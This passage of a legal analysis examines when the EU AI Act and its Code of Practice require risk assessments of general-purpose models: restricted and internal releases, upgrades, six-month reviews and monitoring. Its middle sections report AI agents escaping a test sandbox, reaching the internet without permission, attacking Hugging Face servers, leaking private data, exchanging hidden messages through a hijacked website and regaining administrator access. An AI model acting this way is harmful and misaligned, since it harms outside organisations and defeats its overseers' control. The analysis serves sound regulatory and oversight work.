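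The legal test has no exception for small or private releases. Article 3(10) of the Act, which the law firm Bird & Bird quotes in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, covers any commercial supply "for distribution or use". Giving chosen companies a model so they can secure their own software looks very much like supply for use, even if the provider calls it a preview.

The Code supports this reading, because it lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safety mitigation, alongside filters and refusals. In that sense, a restricted release is a cautious way of putting a model on the market, and the full assessment must be finished first.

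The uncertain part is whether Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview in the EU. *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (Reuters, 17 April 2026) reports that the Commission described Anthropic's cyber security models as not yet available in the EU. If that was accurate, Anthropic had probably not placed Mythos Preview on the EU market, and the deadline for a full assessment and a Model Report had not arrived. Giving even one European bank access on the same terms would probably have placed the model on the EU market. Several of the American recipients also operate in Europe, and if Anthropic supplied the model for their staff to use there, it would be much harder to argue that the model was not on the EU market.

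Two other arguments seem weaker. The law firm CMS suggests in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that the Act might apply because someone could use a model blocked in the EU to hack software there, but it considers this unclear. The provision it cites covers AI systems whose output is used in the EU, whereas the duty to assess systemic risk falls on providers of models.

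CMS also thinks Anthropic could likely rely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development (Article 2(8)). But Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, notes in its analysis of the Act that this exemption covers only activity before a model is placed on the market or put into service. If Anthropic had supplied the model commercially to a user in the EU, the exemption would not have applied, even if the programme was labelled a test.

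Although the model was not available in the EU, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that Anthropic, as a signatory of the Code, had to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", Reuters reported. This is consistent with the Code's continuous duties, but it leaves open when a full assessment is due for a model that has no EU release date.

It also did not get the AI Office access to the model. In May, Regnier said the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Late that month, Commission officials were due to meet Anthropic in San Francisco to ask it to make Mythos available to the EU, Bloomberg reported in *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). By 10 September the EU had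 access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews's *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Giving a public authority access to examine a model is probably not commercial supply, so it would not by itself start the Code's release deadlines.

A company can postpone the full assessment by supplying customers outside the EU first, even though an attack using the model could still reach European hospitals or banks. It must finish the assessment by the time it supplies its first EU customer, however few people have access. Opening the model to the general public later does not count as placing it on the market a second time.

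## Must a model be assessed while only its developer uses it?

The Code requires a full assessment before a model first reaches a customer in the EU. Until then, a developer may use the model in-house for months, for instance to write code, run experiments or help build its successor, and some models never leave the company. The Code sets no date for a full assessment while a model is used only in-house. The continuous duties still apply: light tests at trigger points, adequate security, and a judgement that the risks of carrying on are acceptable.

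Whether even those apply depends on how one reads the Act. They very probably apply if the developer intends to release the model in the EU. Lawyers disagree about whether they apply if it never intends to, and no court has settled the question. The dispute became practical in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of a break-in at another company.

### The case that the duties already apply

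Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, its placing on the market or its use. Development mostly comes before release, so a provider that waited until release to start would seem to ignore the first of these sources. On a narrower reading, the provider only has to check at release for risks that arose during development, such as a flaw introduced by the training data. That reading works for defects that would affect customers later, but it makes little sense for harm that occurs during development, because by release it is too late to prevent it.

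Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate their models, particularly before first placing them on the market, and take measures along the entire lifecycle. Both imply that a provider has duties before its model is on the market. The notification rule in Article 52 implies the same, because its two-week period can start when a provider learns that its model will cross the compute threshold, which may be before training begins.

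The Code is more explicit about internal use. Measure 4.2 prohibits developing, releasing or using a model with unacceptable risks, and nothing limits "use" to use by customers. Loss of control is one of the four risks that developers must assess, and a model can evade its developer's control before any customer uses it.

The European Commission agrees that the duties start early. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes it as saying that they run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This statement to a journalist has no legal force, but the Commission enforces the rules. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are exempt. Andrš considers the question especially important where AI systems create new versions of themselves, since much of that work would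 happen in-house.

### The case that they begin at release

The opposing argument starts from the definitions. Article 3(3) defines the provider of a general-purpose model as a person or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market. Article 55 applies only to providers. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes any model used for research, development or prototyping before it is placed on the market.

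Zhang Ying combines these definitions in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese legal commentary on the Commission's first information requests. Zhang argues that the duties in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models apply only to models that have been released, which leaves a structural gap around research models, but accepts that the text is open to interpretation.

The Act's rules for AI systems strengthen the argument. A system is the finished tool, such as a chatbot or recruitment software, and the model is a component of it. For systems, the Act covers "putting into service", which includes a company's own use. Lawmakers evidently knew how to regulate in-house use, but they included no equivalent for models.

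Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as product legislation built around concepts such as placing on the market. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, identify the Act's related assumption that a model has clear boundaries when its developer deploys it and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. A law built that way does little to address a model that affects the outside world before deployment.

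An escape doesn't put a model on the market either, because a developer whose model breaks into someone else's servers has not supplied it to anyone. Article 2(8) offers only a weak argument for applying the Act anyway. Its exemption for research and testing excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that term refers to deliberate trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, so it probably doesn't cover a test that accidentally spreads to other companies' computers.

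The Code's history gives the narrow reading some support. The second draft added an exception to notification that the drafters meant for internal and experimental models. The Code is also only a way to comply with the Act, so Measure 4.2 cannot extend the Act to a model it does not cover.

Taken literally, though, the argument from definitions would also mean that no company has to evaluate a model before release, because no company would be a provider until then. The sensible solution is to read "provider" as including a company that is preparing to place a model on the market. But this reading doesn't cover a model that the company has no plans to release.

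### Recital 97 and internal use that counts as release

Recital 97 addresses internal use directly and gives some support to both answers. It states that the duties apply once a model is on the market. It then exempts a company's own model used for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. It immediately adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, because of the harm they could do.

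The last sentence could cancel the exemption for the most capable models, so that the duties cover all internal use of them. Or "relevant obligations" could mean only those that apply anyway once a model is on the market. The first reading gives the sentence more effect and fits its stated reason better. But a recital only explains the articles and cannot override them, and no article regulates the internal use of models.

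In its guidelines, the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the developer's in-house use of it is essential to a product or service that the developer supplies to others, or if that use affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Dublin would meet the second condition. One that used such a model to check every request to its public chatbot would probably meet the first. An unreleased model that writes much of the chatbot's code is harder to classify, because the company could work without it, but more slowly.

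If an internal use counts as placing on the market, the developer must complete the full assessment before that use begins, even if the public release is months away. The Model Report is also due before then, unless the AI Office allows the short delay.

In its analysis of the Act, Apollo Research gives arguments for and against covering internal use and also considers the rules on AI systems, which offer another route to coverage. An in-house coding agent is an AI system, and a company that starts using it in the EU puts it into service. According to recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into such a system should be considered to have placed the model on the market. This would cover much in-house use in European offices, but not obviously use by researchers in San Francisco.

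On the readings that seem most plausible, the position is roughly this:

| Model used only inside the company | Do the continuous duties apply? | When is a full assessment due? |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of a model already on the EU market | Yes, because it is legally the same model | Depends on how much the new version changes the risk |
| A model that the company plans to release in the EU | Very probably | Before release |
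| An unreleased model that is essential for serving customers, or whose use affects people's rights in the EU | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Before that use begins |
| A research model that the company will never release | Disputed | Perhaps never |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and should have stayed in an isolated test environment. Based on OpenAI's description, the model at the centre of the incident belongs in the last row.

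OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) reports that the company's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data. An agent here is a running copy of a model that acts through software tools. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the Hugging Face incident the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

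Two models took part in the break-in:

- An internal-only research model did most of it. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other abilities. A small number of staff used it for research.
- GPT-5.6 Sol was already commercially available. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI describes how one of its agents reproduced a successful attack on a Hugging Face server and another copied some private data into a public dataset.

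In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the research model a "pre-release model". A week later it added that it had never intended to release the model publicly. Both models ran with fewer safeguards than customers' versions because the test was meant to measure everything they could do.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and reported their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had directly attacked Hugging Face. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary with the same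 title as the report that the investigation covered 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI had defined as in scope.

The outside investigators did not cover the earlier weeks, which matter most for the timing of assessment, so the evidence for them is mainly OpenAI's own account. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages it should not have been able to send, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

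The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing the model, but the company seems not to have properly judged whether it was safe to run such a model in that environment with so few safeguards. Measure 4.2 calls for that kind of judgement. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. It also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company had used such monitoring on many training runs and most in-house coding work, but not on these tests.

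Applying every customer safeguard would have defeated the purpose of the test, because refusals hide what a model can do. Monitoring doesn't hide this, so an assessment of the test itself could reasonably have required monitoring.

### Which trigger point applied?

There may have been no rule that required this test. OpenAI says in its August summary that it runs such tests to learn what its models can do and to choose safeguards for deployment. It doesn't link this test to a trigger point under the Code.

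OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the Framework that the company keeps as a signatory. Its two examples of trigger points for lighter-touch evaluations are the release of an updated model and reason to believe that a model's risk profile may have materially changed. OpenAI was not releasing the research model, so the first did not apply. If the same terms were in force that summer, the second arguably applied after the alert on 27 June, if not earlier.

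But the research model may have been outside the document's scope. OpenAI applies its risk assessment to models it has released to outside users, and to internal use only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model evades the controls meant to oversee it. Models that get out of a test environment and attack other computers look like a clear example of that risk. Yet OpenAI does not specify in this summary which cases count, or whether it decides this before internal use begins or only after signs of trouble. The full Framework, which the AI Office can access, may be more precise.

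This partial coverage of internal use is probably due more to California law than to EU rules. The same document serves as OpenAI's framework under the state's frontier AI law, which expressly requires large developers to address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the easier case. Assuming that OpenAI sold it in the EU as it did elsewhere, the duties still applied even though these copies were running in a laboratory with reduced safeguards.

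The research model might have come under the Act by the same route. If it shared a large pre-training run with a model on the EU market, it was, on the Commission's reading, a version of that model, regardless of how OpenAI intended to use it. The two models' comparable scale doesn't establish whether they shared one. The same question applies to a third model, whose agents regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. It came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing to release, but had gone through different post-training. If it shared a pre-training run with Astra, the episode is part of Astra's lifecycle.

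### What OpenAI reported to the AI Office

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable under the Act but warn that future ones may not be. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol may well matter here, because it was a released model and so OpenAI had a reportable incident whether or not the Act covers unreleased models. If the research model had acted alone, the duty to report would have depended on that disputed question.

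According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on a May incident involving RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers uncovered the incident and alleged that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation.

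Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported another incident in May, in which its agents took over a German-language website and used it to exchange messages. Euractiv reports that OpenAI did not notify the AI Office. But in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentions an incident report from OpenAI when commenting on the website, though he may have meant the report about Hugging Face.

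All these incidents happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, though the duties had already been in force for most of a year.

### The Commission's questions

The AI Office began with general enquiries. By the end of August it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, covering security, external testing and post-market monitoring. In October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) links the investigation to doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. The problem extends to Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems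 of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more detail on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

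The Commission asks how a company has changed its risk assessment after an accident in its own laboratory, which suggests that it expects the assessment to cover the laboratory. These questions don't commit it to a position on models that will never be released.

The AI Office's powers over such a model are less clear. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market, but this has no effect if the model was never on the market. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that the Office can also obtain access to models, evaluate them and require mitigations. He thinks the Office lacks resources and political backing more than legal powers.

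Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut a model down and is using a different one. OpenAI stopped all training and use of its research model on 25 July, eight days before the Commission could have ordered anything. Pandit wants regulators to specify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a provider has fixed the problem.

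OpenAI has since adopted an internal rule that applies whether or not a model has been released. It requires monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, the rule covers all tool use. Tying the rule to capability avoids disputes over what counts as placing a model on the market, but OpenAI can change the rule because it is the company's own policy.

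## Which changes after release require a new assessment?

After release, a signatory must repeat the full assessment and update the Model Report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the model's risks. It must also do so at least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions. Both rules are in Measure 7.6 of the chapter, which is available on the European Commission's Code page.

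A provider must assess its own changes before customers get them. When something changes outside the company, the provider must assess it within a "reasonable amount of time" after finding out.

### What counts as material

A provider needs to do a new assessment when something undermines its reasoning in the Model Report. An upgrade that improves a model's Finnish probably leaves that reasoning intact. But a model whose parameters have not changed can need a new assessment if, for example, someone publishes a reliable way around the filter that made its cyberattack risk acceptable.

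The Code does not define "material". On a narrow reading, a change is material only if it would probably reverse the provider's decision. On a broader reading, removing something the decision relied on is enough, even if the provider expects to reach the same conclusion from new evidence. The broader reading seems better because, under the narrow one, a provider would have to guess the result of an assessment to decide whether to carry it out. The Code's recital on interpretation also favours readings that serve the purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

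A provider with a numerical safety margin can apply the test fairly concretely. In the earlier hacking example, the tier began at 60 per cent. The model scored 42, and the provider added 6 points for weak elicitation and 9 for six months of improvement at 1.5 points a month, which made 57. Three months later, an upgrade raises the score to 48. If the provider counts only the three months left in the original period, the new total is 48 + 6 + 4.5 = 58.5, and its case still holds. If it counts a new six-month period, the total is 63 and the model has reached the tier. The Code doesn't specify which period to use. If the upgrade had raised the score to 50, the case would fail with either period.

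Small upgrades can add up to the same result. Four upgrades of 2 points each take the model from 42 to 50, even though none looks material compared with the previous version. The provider should therefore compare each new version with the one it last fully assessed, because that is the version the provider's justification describes.

The provider initially decides whether a change is material, and sends an updated report only if it finds that it is. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'* that such decisions, like when to stop testing, shape a model's safety, but that providers do not have to disclose them as decisions. The AI Office can request a signatory's record of its key decisions, but it has to know to ask.

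### The five example grounds

Measure 7.6 gives five examples of grounds for an update:

1. One of the conditions that the provider listed in advance has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive) or affordances have changed materially or will do so.
3. The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so.
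4. A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
5. Something suggests that the earlier assessment is materially inaccurate, such as a major advance in evaluation methods or evidence that the test results are a poor guide to behaviour outside the test.

The conditions in the first ground come from the provider's own Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires the provider to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This ground leaves the least room for argument if the conditions are specific. An outsider can check a condition such as "If any public tool raises the model's hacking score above 50 per cent", whereas "If the model's risk profile changes significantly" only repeats the general test. A provider that wants more discretion will prefer vague conditions, but the AI Office can object early because even an interim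 Model Report must include the conditions.

The way a model is used can change without any change to the model. In a trusted access programme, a provider might give vetted biologists a version that refuses fewer requests. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the research organisation GovAI, lists such programmes among the settings that may materially change a model's biological risk. It finds that evaluations have covered them less consistently than standard releases. A provider that has assessed only the public version would have good reason to assess the biologists' version before giving them access.

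Taken literally, Measure 7.6's ground on incidents covers any near miss involving any similar model, including a competitor's, even if the event reveals nothing about the provider's own risks. Measure 1.3, on reviews of the Framework, has a comparable ground but limits it to incidents likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable. Measure 7.6 has no such limit. The general test probably still applies, so an incident requires an update only if it casts real doubt on the provider's justification, but the omission could also mean that every incident counts.

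The break-in at Hugging Face would meet even this stricter version for GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming OpenAI sold the model in the EU. A competitor with a similar model would at least have reason to check whether its own agents could escape a test environment in the same way.

The fifth ground could also require frequent updates, because evaluation methods keep improving. The word "materially" limits it to advances that matter, such as a new prompting technique that doubles scores on a test the provider relied on. Safeguard failures also fit most naturally under this ground, although the list doesn't mention them. If a provider assumed its filter would stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests and users learn to get half of them through, its assessment is materially inaccurate.

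The list is not exhaustive. A provider can also set a stricter rule in its Framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has a separate part on Model Report updates.

Any of these grounds leads to a full assessment, but the provider can reuse earlier results that still apply. For example, after adding a coding tool, a provider might reassess the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control but reuse most of its earlier results on biological weapons risk.

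### Before the change, or within a reasonable time

An assessment must precede a change only when the change is a deliberate one to the model that triggered the report update, and the provider is making it available on the market. The provider must then complete both the full assessment and the updated report before customers get the change.

A provider has to know whether an upgrade is material before releasing it, so it can't apply this rule without some testing. The practical solution is to run a lighter evaluation on each planned upgrade, and a full assessment if the result is worrying.

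The AI Office may receive an updated report slightly later than it would receive the report for a new model. The provider has five business days to supply the updated report after confirming it internally, so customers could be using the new version for a week before the AI Office can read why the provider considers it safe. The 15-business-day delay for providers acting in good faith can also apply to updates. However, the stated purpose of that delay is to make it easier to place a model on the market, so a provider might have trouble justifying it for an upgrade to a model that is already on the market.

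All other updates, including those prompted by incidents or outsiders' discoveries, are due within a reasonable time after the provider becomes aware of the grounds for them. The same deadline seems to apply to updates prompted by a new version that only the provider's own staff use, because the provider has not made that change available on the market.

The Code does not specify how long a reasonable time is. It treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and the provider also needs time to analyse the risk and write the report, so one to three months seems defensible for a serious problem. Six months is already the routine schedule for a provider's most capable models, so allowing that long would make the separate rule for urgent grounds pointless.

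If the provider can already foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to act before it finishes the new assessment, for instance by restricting access. If the provider doubts its old justification but has not yet concluded that the risks are unacceptable, Measure 7.6 lets it keep selling the model while it investigates.

Because the deadline runs from when a provider becomes aware of a change, the provider has a reason not to look too closely. The duty to monitor a model after release limits this incentive by requiring the provider to gather information that would reveal such changes.

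### The six-month rule

A signatory must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for each model that is among its most capable on the market, even if nothing has gone wrong. Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment whenever this rule applies, so the signatory can't resubmit the old report with a new date. An update for another reason probably restarts the six months, so a signatory that updates a report in month four would next have to update it by month ten.

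The rule covers each provider's own most capable models, even if they lag well behind competitors' models, as long as they still belong to the systemic-risk class. It doesn't cover an older model once the provider has released much stronger ones, even if many more people use the older model. The Code doesn't specify how many models count as a provider's "most capable".

There are three exceptions:

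- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report;
- the provider will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk the provider has identified.

A fixed interval can make safety staff redo paperwork for a model whose risks are the same. The exceptions reduce that problem, but none of them removes the duty to update a report when there are grounds to think the case for accepting the risks no longer holds. For example, a serious incident can require a new assessment of a model that has not changed in a year.

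The exception for an upcoming model could remove scheduled reassessments for a company that releases models quickly. Suppose it places a model on the market on 11 January and plans to release a more capable one on 2 August. The first model's updated report is due on 11 July, but the company can skip it because the new release is less than a month away. Once the new model is out, the old one may no longer be among the company's most capable. If the company keeps releasing stronger models less than seven months apart, it may never owe a scheduled update for any of them. Each new model gets its own full assessment before release, but customers may keep using the old ones for years.

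Measure 7.6 doesn't cover delayed releases. If the August launch moves to November, the company will no longer release a more capable model within a month, so the sensible reading is that the report it put off becomes due at once. Otherwise a company could keep postponing its reports by announcing launches and then delaying them.

The exception for similarly safe or safer models depends on the reference model remaining safe. If the reference model loses that status, for instance because an incident shows that its risks are not acceptable, the provider has up to six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. That is a long time if both models share the same flaw. But the incident would probably also be a ground for updating the report on the model that relied on the exception, and then the shorter "reasonable" period would apply.

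### How can a provider know that nothing has changed?

The no-change exception seems circular, because it excuses a provider from the assessment it would use to find out whether the model has changed. The exception is also strict, because any change in capabilities, propensities or affordances rules it out, whereas Measure 7.6 elsewhere refers to material changes.

Records can help show that a model has not changed. A provider can use a checksum, a short code computed from a file, to show that the parameters are identical to those it tested, because the code almost certainly changes if the file does. It can also log the instructions it gives the model, the tools it connects and the limits it sets on computation. These records would be good evidence that the provider itself has not changed the model. They have to cover every relevant version, because different versions can belong to the same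 model. A company that has upgraded one version cannot use the exception, even if it leaves another untouched for customers who want stability.

Records can't show what outsiders have learned to do with the model. Whether these new uses count as a change in its capabilities depends on what "capability" means. If it means whatever the parameters could do under ideal conditions, the capabilities of a model with fixed parameters never change, and a provider could use the exception indefinitely. A better prompting technique does change them if "capability" means what people can actually get the model to do. The Code's definition of elicitation refers to capabilities that testers can "likely" attain, which fits the second meaning better. Even under the first, a big enough advance in technique would be a ground for an update, because it would show that the original assessment was inaccurate.

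The best check is probably a lighter-touch evaluation shortly before the six months are up, and a provider could schedule a trigger point for it in month five. The evaluation should use current prompting methods and tools, since repeating the January test exactly would mainly confirm that the parameters are the same. Even then, the provider can't prove that nothing has changed, because chance variation in the scores can hide a small change.

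Measure 7.6 doesn't require the provider to run this check or to tell the AI Office that it is relying on the exception. If no report arrives after six months, the AI Office can't tell whether the provider tested the model and found no change or didn't test it, but it can ask. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A provider with logs and a recent test result would be much better able to answer such a request.

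### When an upgrade is a new model

Measure 7.6 applies to changes in an existing model. A new model must go through a full assessment before release even if it doesn't differ materially from the last one, so the assessment an upgrade requires depends largely on whether it counts as a new model or a change to an existing one.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, only a new large pre-training run creates a new model, and anything the provider later does to that model produces a version of it. The Commission defines a model this broadly because techniques such as merging the parameters of several models make it difficult to distinguish one model from another.

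There is no limit on how much a provider can change a model in this way. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier working paper, also concludes that further development by the original provider never creates a new model. A company could use more computation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, double the model's scores and sell the result as a new generation, and it would still legally be a version. Such a large change is material, so the version would need a full assessment before release, much as a new model would. The distinction matters more for medium-sized upgrades, because the provider must assess a model from a new pre-training run but can release a version without a new assessment if it decides the change isn't material.

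The distinction also affects the exception for an upcoming, more capable model. Read strictly, the exception doesn't cover a stronger version of the current model, because the provider has already placed that model on the market. A provider might reply that the Code's glossary defines "model" as a single version when models are compared. The glossary doesn't mention Measure 7.6 among such comparisons, but it lists them only as examples.

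### When another company modifies the model

A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission expects such a change when the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model, though this threshold is only indicative.

If the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the modifier would have to use more than 2 × 10^25 to exceed the limit. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for models with systemic risk is instead a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a sixth of the limit in this example.

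A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model crosses the limit becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model. It must notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55, including assessing systemic risk. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit, and writes in its General FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

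The amount of computation used is a weak guide to the risk from some of the most worrying modifications. If a developer has published a model's parameters, someone else can fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. This may take a tiny fraction of the original computation, yet the result could present much more systemic risk than the original. Since the one-third criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that the modifier has become a provider. The FAQ makes that harder by presenting the criterion as if it were the whole test.

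Below the limit, the original provider remains mainly responsible. It has to choose safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks, given how it distributes the model. If versions without these safeguards spread more widely than it assumed, it has grounds for a new assessment. The original provider may also count as the modifier when customers fine-tune a model through its API. The Commission decides case by case who has made a modification. Control of the parameters may be an important factor, and the original provider usually has that control when customers fine-tune through its API.

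### Five changes to one model

Suppose that a signatory placed a model on the EU market in January, with a hacking score of 42 and a tier that begins at 60. Over the following months, five things happen. If each of them is material, the rules apply roughly as follows:

| Change | Main ground | When the new assessment is due |
|---|---|---|
| A further round of post-training | Changed capabilities or propensities | Before customers get the new version |
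| A new tool | Changed affordances | Before customers get the tool |
| A larger inference budget | Changed capabilities or affordances | Before the provider raises the limit |
| A price cut that multiplies use | Changed use | Probably within a reasonable time, starting when the provider plans the cut |
| A better agent scaffold from an outsider | Inaccurate earlier assessment | Within a reasonable time after the provider learns of it |

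Measure 7.6 names **further post-training** as an example of a change that can require an update, so the only real question is whether its effect is material. The effect of a round of reinforcement learning on programming tasks very plausibly is, since finding and exploiting software flaws draws on the same skills. A round that only teaches the model to refuse more hacking requests doesn't require an update by itself, because it strengthens the provider's case that the risk is acceptable. But it does change the model's propensities, so the provider can no longer use the no-change exception to avoid the six-month report in July. The provider would then have to report unless the new version qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

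Suppose the provider gives the model a new tool for running code on a remote computer. The Code treats versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model, which supports calling this a deliberate change to the model. Whether the provider needs a new assessment depends on what it tested in January. Full evaluations must match how the provider expects people to use the model, including with tools it is planning or considering. If the January tests already included running code, the existing case may cover the change.

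Tools that customers connect themselves are a harder case. A provider that opens a general interface for outside tools makes one deliberate change, but customers may then connect thousands of tools the provider has never seen. It can't assess each one in advance, so the best it can do is test a demanding selection before opening the interface and then watch for tools that go well beyond the ones it tested.

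**A larger inference budget.** The provider now lets the model work on each answer for five times as long. The parameters are the same, but Measure 7.6 gives more inference compute as an example of how a model's capabilities or affordances can change, so the provider has only a weak argument that it changed a setting and not the model. It could more plausibly argue that the January assessment already covered the increase. If it tested the model with ten times the budget customers had then, it has evidence for the new limit. If it tested only the old limit, it has to run the hacking tasks again before raising it.

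Suppose a provider cuts its price from €10 to €2 per million tokens, and use rises eightfold. The model has not changed, but the Code includes the number of users among the sources of systemic risk. If the provider had estimated that misuse would cause one serious attack every 20 years, and attempts rise in line with use, the estimate becomes one every two and a half years.

Even if a provider's risk tiers depend only on capability and the model is still at 42, the provider has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and an eightfold rise in likelihood is hard to call immaterial. Cheaper tokens also let an attacker with a fixed budget make five times as many attempts, so the price cut may have some of the same effect as a larger inference budget.

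When the assessment is due is also arguable. The rule requiring assessment before a deliberate "change to a model" probably doesn't apply, because a price cut is deliberate but isn't naturally a change to the model. However, the ground for an update covers use that *will* change materially. A provider that expects the cut to increase use that much therefore has grounds for an update as soon as it plans the cut, and the reasonable time for completing it starts then. If it plans the cut two months ahead, it could well have to finish the assessment by about the time the new price takes effect.

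**An outsider's scaffold.** A scaffold is software that lets a model plan, use tools and keep working through a long task. Suppose a university group publishes one that raises the model's hacking score from 42 to 50. The provider's January assessment had allowed 6 points for weak elicitation, but the true gap was at least 8, which is direct evidence that the assessment was inaccurate. The provider could reply that 50 is still below the total of 57 it had allowed for. But that total included 9 points for improvements over six months, and the scaffold has used up 2 of them.

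The provider didn't make this change, so it may assess the model afterwards. It is less clear whether the time allowed starts when its staff read the paper or when they reproduce the result. Measure 7.6 requires only reasonable grounds for belief, so a credible paper with working code should be enough to start it. If the provider builds the scaffold into its own product, it is making a deliberate change and must finish the assessment first. Attackers can use the published version from the first day, while the provider is still testing.

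## What must a provider watch once a model is in use?

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires providers to monitor a model from the day it goes on the market until they stop offering it (Safety and Security chapter, Measure 3.5). Monitoring is needed because a provider can respond to an outsider's discovery, such as a better agent scaffold, only if it knows about it. The Code has separate rules for serious incidents, which give providers two to 15 days to send a first report to the AI Office (Commitment 9 of the same chapter).

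### What the provider has to look for

Under Measure 3.5, a provider must gather information that could show that a systemic risk is no longer acceptable or that the Model Report needs updating. It must also make its best efforts to collect evidence for its forecasts of when it will have a model in a higher risk tier.

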